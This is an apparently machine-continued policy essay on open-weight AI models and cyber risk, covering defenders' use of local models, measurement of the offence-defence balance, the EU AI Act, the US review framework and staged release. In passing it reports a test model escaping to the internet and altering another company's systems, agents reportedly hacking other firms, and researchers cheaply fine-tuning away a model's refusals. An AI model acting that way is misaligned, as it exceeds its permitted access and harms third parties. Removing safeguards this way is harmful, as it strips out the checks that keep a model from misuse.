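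Support for the letter grew quickly. It launched with 25 signatories. Constantin (2026), in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*, pointed out that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which had not signed, would gain most from restrictions. By the next day, Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026) counted 32 signatories, including OpenAI. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, put the total at 235 companies in early August. Many signatories have a commercial interest in open models because they sell the chips, cloud services or security products that users of those models need.

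Hugging Face's experience in July is the best evidence that open-weight models can help defenders. The company had a log of more than 17,000 actions by intruders and first tried to analyse it with leading closed models, but their guardrails blocked the attack commands in the log. It then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines and finished in hours what would usually have taken days. The attackers' data, and the stolen passwords and keys in it, never left the company's systems.

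Andrew Ng, in The Batch's *when guardrails go wrong*, called the episode a clear example of why open models make defence easier and so increase safety. Hugging Face drew the narrower lesson that defenders should have a capable model ready on their own infrastructure before an attack, and said the episode was not an argument against safety measures on hosted models. The narrower lesson fits the evidence better, because Hugging Face only needed a model that could read a log of attacks, which takes a good deal less capability than building an attack.

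Defenders can use both hosted models and models they run themselves. When the PHP flaws became public, the Internet Archive used Claude to repair its older PHP versions and simulated attacks with models on its own machines, according to its founder, Brewster Kahle, quoted by Mowshowitz. The Archive was offline only briefly.

The other main argument for openness concerns power. The signatories warn that a few closed models would leave critical technology in the hands of a few providers and create single points of failure. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute, a policy organisation, sees preventing a mass concentration of power as the clearest case for open models, according to *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026). In June, a single government directive cut off every user of Claude Fable 5, and Willison thinks this made the letter's concern about restrictions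 reasonable.

This argument rests on who controls the technology, so it can be right even if open models help attackers more than defenders. It supports having good open models in general, but it does not show that a company should publish a particular model while it is the best available tool for hacking. The signatories do not say what should happen in that case. They ask for protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms", which is sensible for a product that a company can withdraw. Once weights are published, however, the harm that justifies a protection may come from copies that no protection can reach.

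The strongest claim for defenders comes from Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, who says the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI calls this overstated, saying that a hospital cannot adapt as quickly as a ransomware crew, which can change tactics in a week.

Each is right about a different kind of target. One fix to Firefox can protect some 200 million users, most of whom need to do almost nothing. But a hospital may have a scanner that depends on old software its supplier no longer supports, and nobody free to replace it. *the dual use gap*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that small organisations, local governments and the volunteers who maintain free software may similarly lack the tools and staff to benefit from AI, even if it improves defence faster than attack overall.

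### What would show whether attackers or defenders gain more?

In ChinaTalk's interview *cyber apocalypse now*, Saxe, who warned about GLM-5.2 in June, thinks AI has favoured defenders so far but expects governments to train open models such as GLM and Kimi further into powerful cyber weapons. These views are compatible because the balance can change. *Tipping the Scales* (2025), from the think tank CNAS, concludes that neither side's advantage is predetermined, and that it will vary from tool to tool and can be measured by researchers.

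Companies like to announce how many new flaws they have found, but this count is a poor measure of whether defenders or attackers benefit, because it rises in either case. The share of flaws that attackers exploit before they are repaired is a better measure, but it can still mislead. Suppose researchers and criminals find 1,000 serious flaws in a year, and criminals exploit 50 of them before they are repaired. With better AI, they find 5,000, and criminals exploit 150 before they are repaired. Criminals now exploit three times as many flaws, even though the share has fallen from 5% to 3%.

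Losses matter more than either count. The most useful figures would be money stolen, days of service lost and records exposed, reported separately for large companies, small companies and public bodies such as hospitals. If losses fell at large companies and rose at small ones, Delangue and Papadatos would both have been right.

For each serious flaw, researchers could also track how long attackers take to exploit it after a repair becomes public, and how long each kind of organisation takes to install the repair. Epoch's experiment measured the exploit time for one browser and one model. If exploit times keep falling faster than installation times, attackers are gaining an advantage, even if nobody has yet reported a disaster.

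None of this would show how much open weights contribute, because closed models improve at the same time. To find out, investigators would need to record which model an attacker used whenever they seize a server or recover malicious code. They would also need to record how often they tried to identify the model and failed. Otherwise, a short list of confirmed cases could mean that misuse is rare or that investigators seldom find the evidence. They could then compare losses before and after a major open-weight release, especially from attacks that closed models' filters would have blocked. A rise in those attacks, with no similar rise elsewhere, would be much stronger evidence against open release than anything in the dispute over GLM-5.3. If proper investigation found no such rise over a couple of years, that would support Lambert's case much better than six quiet weeks could.

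## What could binding rules or staged access add?

A law could make developers test a model before they publish its weights, give outside testers time to finish, and punish companies that skip either step. It could not retrieve copies that people already hold, or make a clean test result stronger evidence than it is. The European Union has a law of this kind that covers the most powerful open-weight models. The United States has a voluntary review that excludes open-weight models. Developers could also widen access to a model in stages, with or without a law, and publish the weights last.

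### What a law could mend

| Weakness of voluntary stewardship | What a law could require | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Some developers report hardly any tests | Set tests, including adversarial fine-tuning, with published results | Tests still give only a lower bound on capability |
| Outside results arrive after the weights | Access for testers a fixed time before release | Abilities that people discover later |
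| A developer ignores the norm | Fines, or exclusion from the market | Developers beyond the law's reach |
| Each release raises the level already available | A fixed ceiling | Somebody has to choose the ceiling and keep the tests current |
| People share models with their safeguards removed | Duties on platforms and hosting companies | Private copies |

In the earlier example, 20 developers each had a 95% chance of keeping to a norm for a year, which gave a 36% chance that all of them would. If the threat of a fine raised each developer's chance to 99%, the chance that all of them would keep to it would rise to 82% (0.99²⁰). That still leaves almost a one-in-five chance each year that at least one developer will break the norm.

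A fine comes after a model is released, and nobody can undo the release. Making developers wait for a decision before they publish would therefore do more to prevent harm than heavy penalties afterwards, though it would also let officials delay harmless models.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to document how they built and tested each model, give information to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. A provider that publishes its model's weights under a free and open-source licence, with information on the model's architecture and use, is exempt from the first two requirements. The exemption has some logic, because people who can download a model can find out part of what the documents would contain.

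The exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk", which are capable enough to cause widespread harm in the EU. Publishing the weights of such a model does not reduce the harm and makes it harder to stop. Whether or not the weights are open, the provider must test the model (including with simulated attacks), assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure.

The Act presumes systemic risk if training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A common estimate is:

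operations ≈ 6 × parameters used for each token × tokens of training data

Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, which gives 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations, well over the threshold. DeepSeek's V3, the base for R1, uses only 37 billion of its parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the threshold. The Commission can still designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, but it would first have to identify the danger.

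Most people who modify models do not take on these duties. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, someone who modifies a model generally becomes a provider only if the change takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original. Anthropic's researchers needed about $4,400 of computing to make a version of GLM-5.3 without its refusals, a tiny fraction of the cost of training such a model.

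The Commission could not enforce the duties on general-purpose models until 2 August 2026. According to 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, it can since then demand information, evaluate a model and obtain access to it, order corrective measures and impose fines. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, gives the maximum fine as 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. The higher figure applies, so a start-up with a turnover of €50 million could in principle be fined €15 million, or 30% of its turnover.

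In September a Commission spokesman said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases, according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026). For an open-weight model, a recall could remove the developer's download page and its paid service in Europe but not the copies on private machines. The Commission therefore needs to act before publication, and it is unclear how far it can. Stan reports that the Commission can evaluate models before release. But Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026) points out that the Act excludes models used for research and development before they reach the market, and argues that most duties begin only when a provider places a model on the market. That is also when an open-weight developer loses control of its model.

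The Commission first used its new powers on 24 August, when it sent formal requests for information. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their additional duties, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, would not name the recipients. Mistral, which publishes open-weight models, did not immediately say whether it was one of them.

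Virkkunen's questions about how companies prevent the theft of their models and monitor use after release seem to suit closed models better. Theft hardly matters once anyone can download the weights, and the developer cannot monitor private copies. Virkkunen also asked how much access companies give outside evaluators, which matters just as much for open weights.

*‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the EU's AI Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, the companies publicly named in later inquiries, because their agents had hacked other firms. It also reports that lawyers disputed the Act's reach. OpenAI has published weights, but the inquiry did not concern its open models. No public evidence shows that the Commission has used its powers against a developer over an open-weight release. The Commission may also lack the staff to test many models,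 as its evaluation unit had 36 people when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

### The American review leaves out open weights

In June 2026 President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It requires agencies to create a classified process for measuring models' hacking ability and to decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". It also calls for a voluntary arrangement that gives the government and trusted partners up to 30 days' access to models before release (高, 2026, *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*). The order expressly rules out mandatory licensing.

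CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 each came about three weeks after Z.ai released the weights. With thirty days' early access, CAISI could probably have finished both assessments before anyone could download the models.

But the framework that officials showed to companies on 4 August left out open weights. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) reports that it covered only closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking ability, though open-weight models might face review later if their capabilities jumped. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) describes wording under which the framework does not restrict open models after their release. That wording alone would still allow a review before release. The government has not published the text, and in October Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) still listed its coverage as unknown.

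An earlier American rule, issued by the Biden administration in January 2025, restricted exports of the most powerful models' weights but similarly exempted those already public, according to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*. An export ban on a file that anyone can download would achieve little. This is a good reason not to control weights after publication, but it doesn't apply to a review beforehand.

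In *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) argues that whatever justifies supervising closed models also justifies supervising open ones. In a security test, Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 reached the internet through a testing company's mistake and altered another company's systems. Meta then planned to publish the weights of version 1.2. MacCarthy sees no reason to exempt the newer model from the same tests just because its weights would be public.

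Critics object that reviewing an open-weight model's safeguards is pointless because users can remove them. MacCarthy responds that people can also defeat a closed model's safeguards by fine-tuning it or training another model on its outputs. This response is rather weak, because the developer of a closed model can monitor or block both. A better response is that the review should measure what the model can do without its safeguards, as OpenAI and Thinking Machines did in their own tests. The result would then hold even after users removed the safeguards.

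### Opening a model in stages

A developer can widen access to a model gradually instead of keeping it closed or publishing it at once. Thinking Machines proposes this approach so that defenders can prepare and the developer can learn from each stage, but it has not yet said what evidence should justify each step. The conditions in the last column below are one possible answer, based on the weaknesses of testing and patching described earlier.

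| Stage | What it is for | Evidence needed before the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| Vetted defenders use the model on the developer's servers | Finding and repairing flaws early | Defenders have repaired most of the serious flaws the model finds, and users have installed the repairs |
| The public uses a monitored interface | Seeing how people try to misuse the model | The developer catches nearly all misuse that testers stage, and outsiders confirm it |
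| Customers fine-tune the model on the developer's servers | Adapting the model and building defensive tools | The most dangerous version testers can train stays well below a fixed ceiling, and defences are ready |
| Anyone downloads the weights | Private use, unrestricted research and customisation | No later stage |

A developer could check its monitoring by having testers open 50 accounts and stage attacks without warning the staff. Even if the staff caught all 50, the true miss rate could be as high as 6% at 95% confidence, and the result would apply only to similar attacks. That uncertainty may be acceptable for a monitored service, because the developer can fix a weakness after someone finds it.

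The developer can reverse any of the first three stages but not the last, releasing the weights, which needs different evidence. People planning serious harm have good reason to avoid a service that logs their requests, so low misuse during the monitored stage is weak evidence of what they would do with private copies. The developer should rely instead on adversarial fine-tuning and on how quickly defenders can repair what the model can attack.

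Hosted fine-tuning gives customers much of what they want from open weights. They can train the model on their own data while the provider watches for abuse and can cut off access. Thinking Machines sells such a service, called Tinker, so it has a commercial interest in recommending this stage. Hosted fine-tuning is a poor substitute for a hospital that wants an open-weight model to keep patient data on its own machines.

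*Beyond the Binary*, by the Brussels think tank CFG, also suggests letting only verified researchers download models that exceed a safety threshold but have clear scientific value, much as UK Biobank gives approved scientists access to medical data. But one leak would make the weights public for good, as happened with Meta's first LLaMA model. CFG's other suggestion, a sandbox where researchers work with a model without holding its weights, seems safer. If researchers could also inspect the model's internal activity there, the sandbox would preserve much of the value of open weights for safety research.

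Staged access works only until a rival publishes an equally capable model. Z.ai delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks, but going through all these stages would probably take months. A developer that waited that long might lose customers to a competitor that did not, and defenders would lose the extra time anyway. A law could remove this disadvantage, at least where it applies, by requiring every developer whose model exceeds a set level of capability to go through the same stages.

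### Most leading open models come from China

*US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) notes that most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese, which limits what a European or American law can do. The EU's AI Act applies to foreign companies that offer models in Europe, but a company that gives its weights away may have no significant European sales or offices to lose. It could also exclude Europe in its licence. The licence for Meta's Llama 4 withheld rights from people and companies based in the EU, but the files were online and could still be copied into Europe.

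Suppose a law ensured that eight of the 20 developers always complied, while the other twelve, outside its jurisdiction, each remained 95% likely to comply in a given year. The chance that all 20 complied that year would rise from 36% to only 54% (0.95¹²), and stricter penalties for the eight could not raise it further.

MacCarthy thinks a national ban could still work through companies that the law can reach. American law can require Hugging Face to remove a dangerous model and bar cloud companies from running it. The journalist Tony Peng, whom MacCarthy quotes, objects that published weights spread around the world in minutes, so a ban would stop legitimate users while criminals abroad downloaded the model. MacCarthy compares this objection to the argument that gun laws disarm only the law-abiding, and expects a ban to make dangerous models as unattractive to ordinary users as anything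 else on the dark web.

Ordinary users are not the main danger, so the ban would do more good by denying computing power to attackers who have the weights of the largest models but lack the hardware to run them. It would also give foreign developers a reason to have their models tested before publishing them, because a model that no American company could host would lose much of its commercial value. That incentive is weaker for developers whose customers are mostly in China.

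Both writers see an agreement with China as a better answer. MacCarthy thinks cooperation could succeed if it stayed narrow and technical, and proposed starting with the AI safety talks that the two governments had planned for September. MacCarthy also thinks that Washington would have more leverage if all models, open and closed, had to pass safety tests to enter the American market, and that exempting open models gives up that leverage.

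Hedlin wants the United States to build leading open-weight models of its own before proposing to restrict them. If only China had such models, the proposal could look like an attempt to hold back Chinese industry, whereas if both countries had them, both would be giving something up. Hedlin also suggests sharing methods for making open models safer, as the United States once shared nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union. This suggestion is optimistic, because nobody has yet shown that safeguards in a leading model's weights can survive a determined attempt to remove them.

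China has its own reason to cooperate, because attackers can use GLM-5.3 against Chinese hospitals and banks as easily as against American ones. But MacCarthy and Hedlin both wrote about what the talks might achieve, and Hedlin complained that open weights had received surprisingly little attention.

### Would rules protect a few large firms?

Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia have argued through an open-weight coalition that early limits on models would leave the market to a few closed companies, according to 高's article on the White House meeting. On 2 December the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, also urged American lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*).

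The cost of testing is probably not the main problem. A rule could apply only to models above a high capability threshold, and companies that train those already spend many millions. Epoch AI's unusually thorough attempt to attack Firefox with GLM-5.3 cost a little over $100,000. A government institute could also run the required tests for free.

Secrecy and official discretion are more serious problems. Stan (2026) notes in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that large companies got to see the American framework while open-source developers were mostly left out. A small company cannot design a model to stay below a threshold it has never seen. 高 reports that, at the government's request, OpenAI first released its GPT-5.6 models only to trusted partners, whom officials approved one by one. With the same power over open weights, officials could favour some developers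 or delay others indefinitely.

A law could limit this risk by setting public criteria and a deadline for the regulator to decide. After the deadline, a developer could publish unless the regulator had given reasons for refusal that a court could review. Closed firms would still have some advantages. CFG accepts that some models may become too dangerous for any form of open release, which could leave most of the world without access to them. Companies that kept such models on their own servers would then face no competition from open models of similar capability, so a law that blocked the release of weights would also need rules on whom those companies must serve.
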